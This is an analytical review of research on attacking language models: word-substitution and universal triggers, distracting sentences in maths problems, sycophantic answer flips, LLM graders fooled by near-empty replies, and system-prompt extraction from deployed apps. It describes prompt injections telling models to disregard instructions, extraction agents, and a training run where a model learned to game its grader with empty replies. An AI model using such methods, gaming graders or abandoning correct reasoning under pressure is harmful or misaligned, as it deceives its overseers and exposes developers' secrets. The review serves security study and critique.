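| Llama, reasoning | 60.2 | 29.7 | 45.7 | 44.8 |
| Mistral, film reviews | 87.9 | 16.1 | 17.9 | 23.0 |
| Mistral, news | 66.0 | 26.4 | 38.3 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 59.9 | 31.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 |

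Attacks using stated confidence beat the earlier ones in all six cases, and ranking the words helped in five. So a user who receives only text can still get some of the guidance that the probabilities used to give. But the gains are uneven. For Mistral on film reviews, the attack using stated confidence with random words beat the best earlier attack by less than two points.

The high success rates on the reasoning questions are less impressive than they look. Both models got only about 60% of these yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get about half, so many of their answers were probably close to changing anyway. The earlier attacks also did well on these questions. Formento and colleagues checked whether the synonyms preserved the meaning by using an automatic similarity score and a threshold taken from earlier work, including TextFooler. This kind of check later turned out to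 be too loose, and a few of the altered reviews printed in the paper are hard to understand. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore be fair readings of garbled text.

Formento and colleagues also tested the attack on GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from 2024. Its stated confidence was about as informative as that of the small models, or slightly more, but it was harder to fool. The attack turned 15% of its correct answers wrong on film reviews, 9% on news and 30% on the reasoning questions. These rates rose to 28%, 15% and 37% when the attack had more synonyms to choose from and ranked words by the effect of removing them. Every task in the study had a short list of possible answers. A chatbot writing a paragraph has no single answer whose confidence an attacker can lower, and Formento and colleagues leave that case to later work.

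## Can a few added words make a capable model answer wrongly?

A universal trigger is a short phrase that, once found, anyone can add to any input without first ranking that input's words. Such phrases existed for the small language models of 2019. The evidence for newer models is weaker than the headlines suggest. The most reliable additions tend to be hints about the answer rather than irrelevant remarks.

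### One word for almost any sentence

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined the trigger they were looking for as

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t, x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input from a dataset, $f(t, x)$ is the model's output when the trigger $t$ is placed before $x$, and $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong answer the researchers want. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives that answer a high probability. Because the formula averages over the dataset, a word achieves a low average loss only if it works on many inputs. The search started from a filler word and kept swapping in words that lowered the average. It chose them using the model's gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes in the numbers representing each word. Computing these gradients requires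 access to the model's internals.

Three models that judge whether one sentence follows from another were tested on pairs where it does. They were right 89.94% of the time on average, but adding a single word to the second sentence cut this to 0.55%. The search for this word used only two of the models, yet the third model's accuracy fell just as far.

A change of meaning can't explain all of the wrong answers. Several of the successful words were negations, which arguably change what a sentence means, but an unrelated noun also pushed accuracy below 1%. Wallace and colleagues attributed the effect to the training data, from which the programs had learned to associate certain words with certain answers. On pairs of sentences that contradict each other, the best triggers lowered accuracy by only about 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

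The search may not need gradients. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a program that sorts film reviews. They also tried a random search, which drew words at random and kept those that raised the program's loss most. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 0.91 to 0.11 with three words from the random search, and to 0.09 with the gradient search. Someone who sees only a model's probabilities could run the random search. However, the chosen words were harsh descriptions of a film, and a human reader might also take a review that opens with them as negative. Wallace and colleagues had excluded such words from their test on film reviews, and three unrelated words still cut accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%.

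### Ordinary words in a hostile instruction

In *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications*, Levi and Neumann (2024) tested inserted words on two open language models, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. They took 35 test cases from an earlier study, each with its own system prompt. In every case, the user's message contained a prompt injection, telling the model to disregard its other instructions and print a fixed phrase. They used two phrases, an offensive one and a harmless one that the model had to reproduce exactly with nothing added. The inserted words were meant to make the injection succeed where it failed without them.

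The search added words at the positions that brought the reply closest to the wanted phrase, for up to ten rounds. A second model, either Llama 2 or the older T5-base, measured how close the reply was. Often a single ordinary word was enough, sometimes a German or Romanian one.

Levi and Neumann compared this with a cruder method that surrounds the user's message with rows of 10 to 150 punctuation characters to separate it from the rest. The table shows in how many of 35 cases the plain instruction already worked, and how many more each method added.

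| Target and phrase | Plain instruction | Added by separators | Added by words (T5-base) | Added by words (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, offensive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2, exact | 10 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Flan-T5, offensive | 3 | 18 | 11 | 13 |
| Flan-T5, exact | 4 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

Over all four rows, the separators added 41 successes and the words added 28 or 31, depending on the second model. The words did better only against Llama 2 when Llama 2 also guided the search, and then by one and two cases. Their main advantage is that they are inconspicuous, because a simple filter can catch a row of symbols but can't easily distinguish a planted word from a typo.

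The comparison didn't include words picked at random, so it is hard to know how much the careful choice of words mattered. If an instruction nearly works already, almost any small change might make it work. The models are also old, and the attack only made them produce fixed phrases. Levi and Neumann left the leaking of hidden prompts to future work, so their results are no evidence that an inserted word can make a model reveal a secret.

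### Cats and mathematics

The best-known triggers for reasoning models come from Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. They used a method called CatAttack to look for irrelevant sentences that make a model get mathematics problems wrong. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. Because R1 is slow and expensive to query, they searched for these sentences using DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same company.

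They sampled 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 already got wrong. For each of the remaining 1,618, GPT-4o added text before or after the problem, and another model compared V3's answer with the known solution. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. This produced 574 altered problems that V3 got wrong, a success rate of 35%. R1 then got 114 of these wrong, or 20%.

The researchers checked R1's failures by hand. Only about 60% of those altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1 made a real error on about 80% of that group. That leaves real errors on roughly 55 of the 1,618 problems, or 3.4%. Even this may overstate the effect of the added text, because the selection had removed only the problems that V3 couldn't solve, and R1 might have failed some of the rest without any added text.

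From the successes, Rajeev and colleagues took three sentences that don't depend on the problem: general advice about saving money, trivia about how much cats sleep, and a question about whether the answer might be around a particular number. They added these to 225 further problems from nine sources and ran each problem six times with and without them. They tested R1 and a smaller "distilled" model trained on R1's outputs.

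#### What the "300%" measures

According to the abstract, the likelihood of a wrong answer increases by more than 300%. heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models* repeated this figure without the underlying rates. R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is an increase of 200%, not 300%. On 225 problems, that is about ten wrong answers instead of three or four. The distilled model's error rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

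Even the tripling doesn't compare like with like. The 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. The 1.5% is the average error rate for a single attempt at the unaltered problem, estimated from ten runs of each. That baseline allows for the randomness of one answer, but not for the two extra chances. If a model fails 1.5% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in three attempts is

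$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4%. The same sum for the distilled model gives about 8.2%, slightly more than the 8.0% observed. So three sentences with no effect whatever could have produced both headline figures.

This is the extreme case, though. A model's errors probably cluster on the hardest problems, so three attempts would often fail on the same ones. If the same few problems failed every time, three attempts would still produce a wrong answer on 1.5% of problems. The true figure for chance lies between these extremes. Rajeev and colleagues could have calculated it from their ten existing runs by taking them three at a time and counting the problems with at least one wrong answer.

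The figures for single triggers avoid this problem because they compare one attempt with one attempt. The table shows each error rate as a multiple of the baseline.

| Model | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Trigger 3 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Distilled model | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The single triggers have an average ratio of about 1.6 for R1 and 1.5 for the distilled model. For R1, that is roughly two more wrong answers in 225 problems. The ratios have no error bars, and with so few failures, a couple of problems could change them considerably. The effect is probably real, but it is small.

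Rajeev and colleagues don't label the triggers in these results. If the triggers follow the order of the paper's earlier list of examples, the second is the sentence about cats. That sentence would then have had no effect on R1 and raised the distilled model's errors by about a quarter, but in the abstract they write that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The third trigger would be the suggested number, which they call the most effective type.

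A later version for a 2025 conference tested more models on 1,000 grade-school problems and found error increases of up to 700%, according to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*. Models solve nearly all such problems, so their error rate can still be low after a large percentage increase.

#### Longer answers

The triggers also seemed to make models write more, which costs money even when the answer is right. This table gives the percentage of replies that were longer than each multiple of the original reply's length.

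| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| Distilled model | 42.2 | 32.5 | 15.3 |

These figures also lack a baseline. A reasoning model's replies to the same question vary in length from run to run, so some would be 50% longer than the original even without a trigger. The paper doesn't report how often this happens when the unaltered problems are rerun. The numbers for the distilled model are high enough that chance probably doesn't explain all of them, but it's harder to tell for o1 and o3-mini.

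In one printed example, the trigger misled R1, which took it for a hint. R1 had solved a geometry problem correctly in 2,346 tokens. When a sentence suggesting a number was added, it used 16,420 tokens, ran into a contradiction and settled on that number. Its written solution gave the suggestion in the question as a reason.

#### Newer models

A search found no 2026 rerun of the three CatAttack triggers on newer models. The closest recent work tests other kinds of disturbance. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 in a trial of typing errors, with 100 examples from each dataset. On the older GPT-4o, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 42% to 90%, but swapped letters lowered it to 70%. Unlike CatAttack's triggers, typing errors alter the wording of the problem itself. CatAttack's rates, already low for R1, could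 be higher or lower on models several generations later.

### When the user pushes back

Users often question a model's answer or propose another, and suggesting a wrong number is a mild form of this. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in without new evidence. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged nine leading reasoning models over several turns. Most held out significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine, and social pressure worked on some.

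*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), by the same researchers, examines a model's written reasoning when the model gives in. Each conversation began with a question, followed by eight challenges in shuffled order. Some challenges expressed doubt, some appealed to experts or to what other people think, and some proposed a specific wrong answer, but none contained new evidence. The researchers mainly tested Qwen3-32B, an open model whose reasoning the user can switch on or off. For each question, they found the first turn at which a correct answer became wrong (a "flip") and used a model to judge which answer the reasoning supported.

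| Questions | Reasoning | Flip rate | First flips examined | Reasoning still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 67 | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 179 | 12.8% |
| Harder, 14 subjects | On | 17.5% | 40 | 50.0% |
| Harder, 14 subjects | Off | 37.1% | 82 | 14.6% |

With reasoning on, the model gave in less than half as often. But in about half of the cases where it still gave in, it reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave a wrong one in its reply. In one example, the user only asked whether the model was sure of its answer to a question about where tonsil tissue is found. The model worked through the question again, concluded that the answer was C, and replied D.

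Li and colleagues conclude that the separate reasoning creates this gap between reasoning and answer, but the percentages make the effect look bigger than it is. On the general-knowledge questions, the number of mismatches rose from 23 of 179 flips (12.8%) without separate reasoning to 34 of 67 (50.7%) with it. The other flips, where the reasoning was also wrong or reached no clear conclusion, fell from 156 to 33. Most of the increase in the percentage therefore comes from separate reasoning preventing these other failures.

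The mismatch seems to be real. GPT-4o, acting as a second reader, named the same answer in 86 of 100 such cases and found no clear conclusion in 13. In 84% of the mismatches, the token probabilities at the end of the reasoning showed the correct letter as the most probable next answer, but the full reply gave a different one. The mismatches were concentrated in the turns where the user had proposed a specific wrong letter.

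One possible fix, rewriting the answer to match the reasoning, lowered final accuracy by 2.6 points on the general-knowledge questions and 1.7 points on the harder ones. By then the reasoning also mentioned the user's wrong option, and the rewritten answer often gave that option instead.

Mathematics was much more resistant. Only 4.3% of answers to grade-school problems flipped, and the reasoning was still right in 32% of those cases. Li and colleagues suggest that a numerical answer is just the last step of the calculation, so it has little chance to differ from the reasoning. Two other open models flipped only 9 to 21 answers on each set of questions, too few to show whether the pattern is general. Where it does occur, customers of a service that withholds the reasoning see only the wrong answer and can't tell that the model had worked out the right one.

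### Graders that accept empty answers

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the work of other models. Suppose the bookshop runs a quiz and has a model compare each entry with the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models used this way often accept an entry consisting of a single punctuation mark.

They found this by accident while training a model by reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards correct answers and the model learns to produce more of what earns a reward. The training collapsed. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and the grader kept marking them as correct.

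The researchers then tested a range of graders with ten near-empty replies, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and generic opening phrases in several languages. Each grader was given the question, the correct answer and the near-empty reply, and judged whether the reply was right. The table gives the percentage of these replies that each grader wrongly accepted over five sets of reasoning questions, most of them mathematical. "Worst" is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

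| Grader | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |

These failures are far larger than any in the CatAttack results, and they need no statistical correction because the correct acceptance rate is zero. The rates vary with the material, though. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the near-empty answers on one general set and 28.2% on competition mathematics.

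Qwen2.5-72B also did much worse than its smaller relative. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), attributes the weakness to graders solving the question themselves instead of judging the reply, and says larger models do this more. A grader that has just worked out the right answer might find that it matches the reference and output "yes", even though the candidate wrote nothing. Zhao and colleagues offer only a preliminary hypothesis about the pattern across sizes, but one of their experiments fits this account. When they removed the question from the grader's input, leaving it nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's average error on grade-school mathematics dropped from 87.6% to zero. On one set of general reasoning questions, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this account can't explain all of the errors.

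Having the grader reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts gave mixed results. For Qwen2.5-72B, this reduced the error rate on one general set from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised it to 95.5% on grade-school mathematics. Training a grader to reject near-empty answers worked better. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on the combined set accepted 0.1% of the near-empty answers on average, and it agreed with human markers as closely as GPT-4o did.

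Graders are also easiest to fool when an answer contains only a trigger. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) collected other short strings that fool graders and found that they worked much less often when added to a complete but wrong solution. They succeeded 58.1% of the time on one specialised grader and at most 23% on general-purpose graders from the Qwen and Gemma families. Even these lower rates matter for a company that trains models on a grader's verdicts, because a model can discover whatever the grader rewards and learn to repeat it.

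### Are people distracted in the same way?

Rajeev and colleagues assume, without having tested anyone, that people ignore CatAttack's triggers. This is plausible for the advice on saving money and the trivia about cats, but less so for the suggested number. Psychologists have long known that people's numerical estimates shift towards a number they have just heard, an effect called anchoring, and many students would doubt a correct solution if they saw a different answer suggested on the exam paper.

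Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tested both models and people on trick questions in *DNR Bench*, though not on the CatAttack sentences. Its 150 prompts include questions about documents that don't exist, sums that make no sense and questions that lack the information needed to answer them. DeepSeek R1 scored between 0% and 4% in each of the five categories, and some reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as much as necessary. The team gave 25 of the prompts to engineers and researchers at their own company, who had little difficulty seeing what was wrong.

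The gap between people and models on these prompts is probably narrower than it looks. The test's limit of 1,000 tokens penalises models that reason at length. With instructions describing the expected behaviour, R1's score rose from 0% to 100% on the invented documents and from 0% to 76% on the faulty sums. The automated grader agreed with the researchers' labels on only 85% of the human replies. The volunteers were a small group of technical staff, who may be better than most people at spotting a badly posed question.

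A trick question also differs from a sound question with a distracting sentence attached. To compare people with R1 directly, researchers would have to give people CatAttack's 225 problems with and without the three sentences. Many people would fail the olympiad problems either way, so researchers would need to measure how many extra mistakes the sentences cause, and most of the evidence would have to come from the easier problems.

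## How often do deployed applications reveal their hidden instructions?

Suppose a customer asks the fictional bookshop's assistant for its instructions, and it replies that it must recommend books from stock, be polite and never take more than 10% off. The real limit is 15%, so the assistant has made up at least part of its system prompt, and the customer has no easy way of noticing. Language models can easily write a plausible set of rules for a bookshop. Anyone who claims to have recovered a hidden prompt therefore has to show that the text was in the model's context.

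Strangers have extracted the prompts of more than 30 AI products and posted them in public collections, according to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026). In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the collected prompts of 88 commercial products and concluded that roughly 40% contain at least one instruction that works against users, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. They checked the texts by repeating extractions and comparing different collections. If a text were nevertheless invented, a company could be wrongly accused of giving such an instruction.

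The surest way to check recovered text is to compare it with the real prompt, but outsiders rarely have that. Instead, they usually check whether separate attempts produce the same text. The evidence is stronger if the text contains details a model couldn't have guessed, or if another model given the text as its prompt behaves like the original application.

### Checking by agreement

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used agreement between replies to judge whether a service had revealed its real prompt. They set up services with prompts they already knew, sent each one up to 105 different queries and collected the replies. Replies that copy the real prompt share its wording, whereas invented prompts tend to differ from one reply to the next.

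To put a number on this, they trained a small language model on 16,000 replies for which they knew the right answer. It looks at one reply, $e_i$, together with the other replies from the same service, and predicts what fraction of the real prompt $e_i$ contains. The order of the other replies can affect the prediction, so the final score is an average over different orders:

$$P(e_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(e_i \mid \pi(e_{j \neq i}))\big]$$

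Here $f$ is the trained model and $\pi$ is an ordering of the other replies. The attacker takes the highest-scoring reply as the guess and trusts it if its score is above 0.9.

A guess counted as an exact match if it contained every sentence of the real prompt word for word. For an approximate match, the researchers looked for the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt $p$ and the guess $g$, gaps allowed, and required that

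$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p, g)|}{|p|} \geq 0.9$$

An approximate match on a 200-token prompt can miss 20 tokens, which is enough to leave out both the bookshop's discount limit and its supplier's address.

The study covered 11 models and three collections of prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts recovered for six of the models, averaged over the collections. The approximate rates for the other five were between 83.5% and 94.5%.

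| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7 | 67.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 44.6 | 87.0 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 63.3 | 86.0 |

These models are now outdated, and the test was easy for the attacker. None of the prompts included an instruction to keep anything secret. One of the three collections consisted of messages people had typed to ChatGPT, such as a request for a haiku, which don't much resemble a commercial application's instructions.

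When the score was above 0.9, the guess was right more than 90% of the time, or 80% for Alpaca. But for every model except Alpaca, at least 83.5% of all guesses were right, so an attacker who ignored the score and trusted every guess would have done nearly as well. The score was more useful for Alpaca, where only 68% of all guesses were right. Every service in the experiment had a prompt, so the model that produced the scores was never trained on services that had no prompt and made one up.

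Zhang and colleagues then tried commercial products, where they could check one result because a version of Claude 3's system prompt was public. They recovered the prompt in several languages, translated it back into English and found that the versions agreed with one another. But all of the versions lacked three sentences from the prompt published nine days earlier and included one new sentence. Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic had probably changed the prompt. The new sentence, about links and videos, makes this the more likely explanation. However, the three missing sentences all dealt with contentious opinions and stereotypes, and a model that left out such passages every time would also have produced matching versions.

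### Automatic queries and working copies

Researchers soon began generating queries automatically instead of writing them by hand. In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) developed queries using their own model and a set of known prompts, and sent them to 50 applications on Poe, a platform where people publish chatbots. They recovered the exact hidden instructions of 34 applications (68%), while earlier handwritten queries recovered those of 10 (20%).

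All 50 developers had made their prompts public, which let the researchers verify every result but also makes the sample unusual. Of the 7,165 Poe applications that Hui and colleagues surveyed, 55% had confidential prompts, and a developer who publishes a prompt has little reason to tell the model to guard it. The researchers report that the attack worked equally well on public and private prompts in an application of their own. This shows that Poe's privacy setting doesn't affect the attack, but developers who keep their prompts private may still write different kinds of prompts.

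Someone who wants to copy an application doesn't need its exact instructions. In *PRSA* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues used a few inputs and outputs to infer a new prompt meant to do the same job. This worked for 46.1% of prompts on sale in online marketplaces and 52% of applications in app stores, compared with 17.8% and 39% for earlier methods. In the marketplaces, an attack cost between 1.3% and 12.3% of the prompt's price. In Math, an educational application with more than a million conversations in OpenAI's store, the attack revealed an "Easter egg" that nobody had reported before.

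Hui and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also check a recovered prompt by installing it in an application of their own and comparing its outputs with those of the original. Zhang and colleagues had used a similar comparison to find out which model a service ran on. They gave their recovered prompt to six candidate models and picked the one whose replies were most like the service's. They were right for 43 of 60 services, whereas guessing would have been right for about 10. However, comparing outputs tests only the parts of a prompt that affect ordinary replies. A copy of the bookshop's assistant could recommend the same books as the original even if its prompt lacked the supplier's address.

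### A count of 1,200 applications

In a 2026 study, Yang and colleagues tested 200 deployed applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category, then sent them queries from open-source security communities, ten times each.

Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked their system prompts, and the rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms. Serpa and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs, the user-made versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's store, were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

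#### How sure are the leaks?

Yang and colleagues didn't have the real prompts, so they asked the developers they could reach whether the recovered text was genuine. When they couldn't reach the developer, they required at least 7 of the 10 replies to the same query to agree in content, and two researchers to judge independently that the text was a leak.

The researchers contacted 368 developers but don't report how many confirmed a leak. If each developer had one application in the sample, developers could have confirmed at most about a third of the 1,064 cases. The rest depend on the repeated replies and the two reviewers.

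The rule of seven rarely passes invented text that varies from one reply to the next. An invented text that appeared in one reply out of five would pass in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten replies. But a text that appeared in nine replies out of ten would pass 99% of the time, whether it was real or invented. The rule may also reject real leaks that appear only occasionally, which would make the count too low.

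It seems unlikely that the models invented most of the texts in this sample. These were finished applications, which normally have a system prompt to recover, and some of the texts contained details a model couldn't have guessed. When Yang and colleagues told the developer of a travel planner that its key to a mapping service was exposed, the developer cancelled the key, so it was presumably real. A recovered text with only general rules about travel is weaker evidence, since a model set up as a travel planner could make those up. Some of the 1,064 cases may be partly invented, but a great many would have to be wrong to change the conclusion that most of these applications leak their instructions.

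The figure may not apply to companies that run assistants on their own sites, like the bookshop. The sample consists of public applications on platforms that make them easy to build and share, and their developers may take less care than a company with a security team.

#### What leaked

Every leaked prompt revealed what the application was supposed to do and the rules it followed, which is enough for a competitor to copy the application. More sensitive content was much rarer. The numbers of applications in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

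| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Details of tools and workflows | 5.1% | 54 |
| Private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys | 1.6% | 17 |
| Security rules for the underlying model | 0.8% | 9 |

The security rules came mainly from one platform and described how the underlying model should recognise and refuse attacks.

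About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had an instruction in them forbidding disclosure. The researchers could read only the leaked prompts, so they could not tell how many of the 136 applications that did not leak had the same instruction. The 52% figure therefore does not establish that such instructions are useless.

In this sample, a ban on disclosure failed in at least 80% of the applications that had it, but the figures can't show whether it made any difference. If 52% of the 1,064 applications that leaked had the ban, that is about 553. If all 136 applications that didn't leak also had it, then 553 of 689 protected applications leaked, or 80%, and the ban would have helped somewhat, since every application without it leaked. If none of the 136 had it, then every protected application leaked, compared with 79% of the unprotected ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the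 failures to a shift in the model's attention from the ban to the user's query, and propose a defence based on that.

#### How vendors and developers responded

All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid the researchers bounties. The other four assigned no severity. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty programme, because they aren't separate bugs that someone can fix directly. When the paper appeared, Yang and colleagues were still waiting to hear what the platforms would change.

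Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could see the system prompt. Some removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys. These repairs make a leak less harmful, but they don't stop the prompt from leaking.

### An agent with a perfect score

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the highest success rate in this literature. They built JustAsk, an AI agent that talks to other models to recover their system prompts, and report that it succeeded on all 41 commercially available models they tested.

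JustAsk has 28 approaches, which the researchers wrote in advance and which don't change. What it learns is which approach to use on a particular target. It does this with a standard formula for choosing between options with unknown payoffs:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_s$ is the success rate of approach $s$ so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $N$ is the total number of attempts and $c$ is a constant. A high success rate or a small number of trials raises the score, so the agent returns to approaches that have worked but still tries those it has rarely used. The agent could make up to 20 attempts on each target.

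JustAsk had little to learn on most targets, because 33 of the 41 models answered a single request. Its learning is clearer in a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, where the researchers knew the real prompt. After three attempts, an agent that simply asked had produced the closer text, with a similarity of 0.801 to the real prompt against JustAsk's 0.756. After ten, JustAsk had reached 0.889, while the other agent had not improved.

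#### What counted as success

Zheng and colleagues had no real prompt to compare with for most of the 41 models, so they measured how closely the recovered texts agreed with each other. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of lists, which is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. They did this for texts from the same approach (self-consistency) and from different approaches (cross-consistency), and defined success as an average of at least 0.7 across the two scores.

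The result depends heavily on this threshold. Of the 41 models, 37 pass at 0.75, 30 at 0.80 and 19 (46.3%) at 0.85. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.7 after looking at the scores of attempts they regarded as successes and failures. The paper is also unclear about what they measured, because a caption mentions self-consistency scores for 2 models and cross-consistency scores for 32, but the table under it lists both for all 41.

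A higher threshold wouldn't remove the main problem, which is that a model can invent the same thing every time. Bayes' rule shows how much agreement is worth as evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{invented} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{invented})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{invented})}$$

Suppose that a recovered text is as likely to be real as invented, that copies of a real prompt agree 90% of the time and that inventions agree 10% of the time. Agreement then raises the odds that the text is real from 1:1 to 9:1. But if the model learned a standard description of itself in training, its inventions may also agree 90% of the time. In that case, agreement leaves the odds at 1:1.

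#### Signs of invention

Much of what JustAsk recovered looks like a standard description. Zheng and colleagues class 68% of the texts as "weak semantic", meaning they contain little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest. Another 29% have detailed rules. Only one text, from xAI's Grok, is a word-for-word copy. In the paper's example of a successful recovery, two texts name the same maker and promise to be helpful, safe and honest. Their similarity is 0.891. A model with no system prompt could easily write both.

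Some of the 41 models may have had no system prompt. Zheng and colleagues accessed them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. People who use a model through a programming interface normally write the system prompt themselves, and can leave it out. A provider may add its own instructions, but the paper doesn't establish that all 41 models had them.

Some of the recovered texts also show more specific signs of invention. Eleven of the models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their developer. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the approach, and still passed with a score of 0.770. Zheng and colleagues attribute these mistakes to training on text written by other companies' models. That is probably right, but it means that this part of the texts came from training and not from a hidden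 prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-codex had written its "recovered" text as a fictional template.

A control would have helped, such as running JustAsk on models that certainly had no system prompt and counting how many passed. The researchers could also have compared texts from different models. If those were nearly as similar as two texts from the same model, the score would mostly reflect what all such models tend to write about themselves.

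#### Comparisons with known prompts

Zheng and colleagues could compare the recovered text with the real prompt for a few products. Their main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which uses helper agents with their own prompts. Other people had already extracted these prompts from the software that users install. For the helper that explores code, the similarity between the recovered and real prompts was 0.94. The similarity was 0.89 for Grok, whose prompt xAI had published. Among two open-source programming tools, it was 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

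High similarity doesn't guarantee that the content is right. In an example from *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the real instruction tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise the events. The paper compares this with a version that tells the agent to refuse to do either, and with a correct version in different words and format. On a common measure of word overlap, the refusal version scored 84 out of 100 and the correct one 27. A measure that takes meaning into account also scored the refusal version higher, at 97 against 87. These measures compare texts token by token, while JustAsk's compares whole texts, so its errors may not be the same size. But a text that gave the bookshop's limit as 50% instead of 15% would probably score very high on any of them.

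For Claude Code, there is good evidence beyond the score that JustAsk recovered the substance of a real prompt. Both texts forbid the helper to create, change or delete files, a rule an outsider wouldn't expect of a programming tool. This finding applies to products that have such a prompt, as of January 2026, when the extractions took place.

Zheng and colleagues also found that consistency and similarity to the real prompt rose together as conversations went on, with a correlation of 0.94. They take this as support for using consistency where the real prompt is unknown. But they could calculate the correlation only for models with known prompts, so it can't show what consistency means for other models. They acknowledge as a limitation that the score measures agreement rather than accuracy when there is no public prompt to compare with.

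### Tests with planted prompts

Zheng and colleagues tested whether instructions against disclosure help. They wrote the system prompts for four models themselves, so they knew exactly what there was to find. The simple version of the instructions was one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The detailed version described the attacks in JustAsk's collection and told the model how to respond to them. The table shows how similar the recovered text was to the planted prompt.

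| Model | No protection | Simple instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the similarity by an average of 6.0% and the detailed one by an average of 18.4%. All scores stayed above 0.5, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as substantial leakage even with the best protection.

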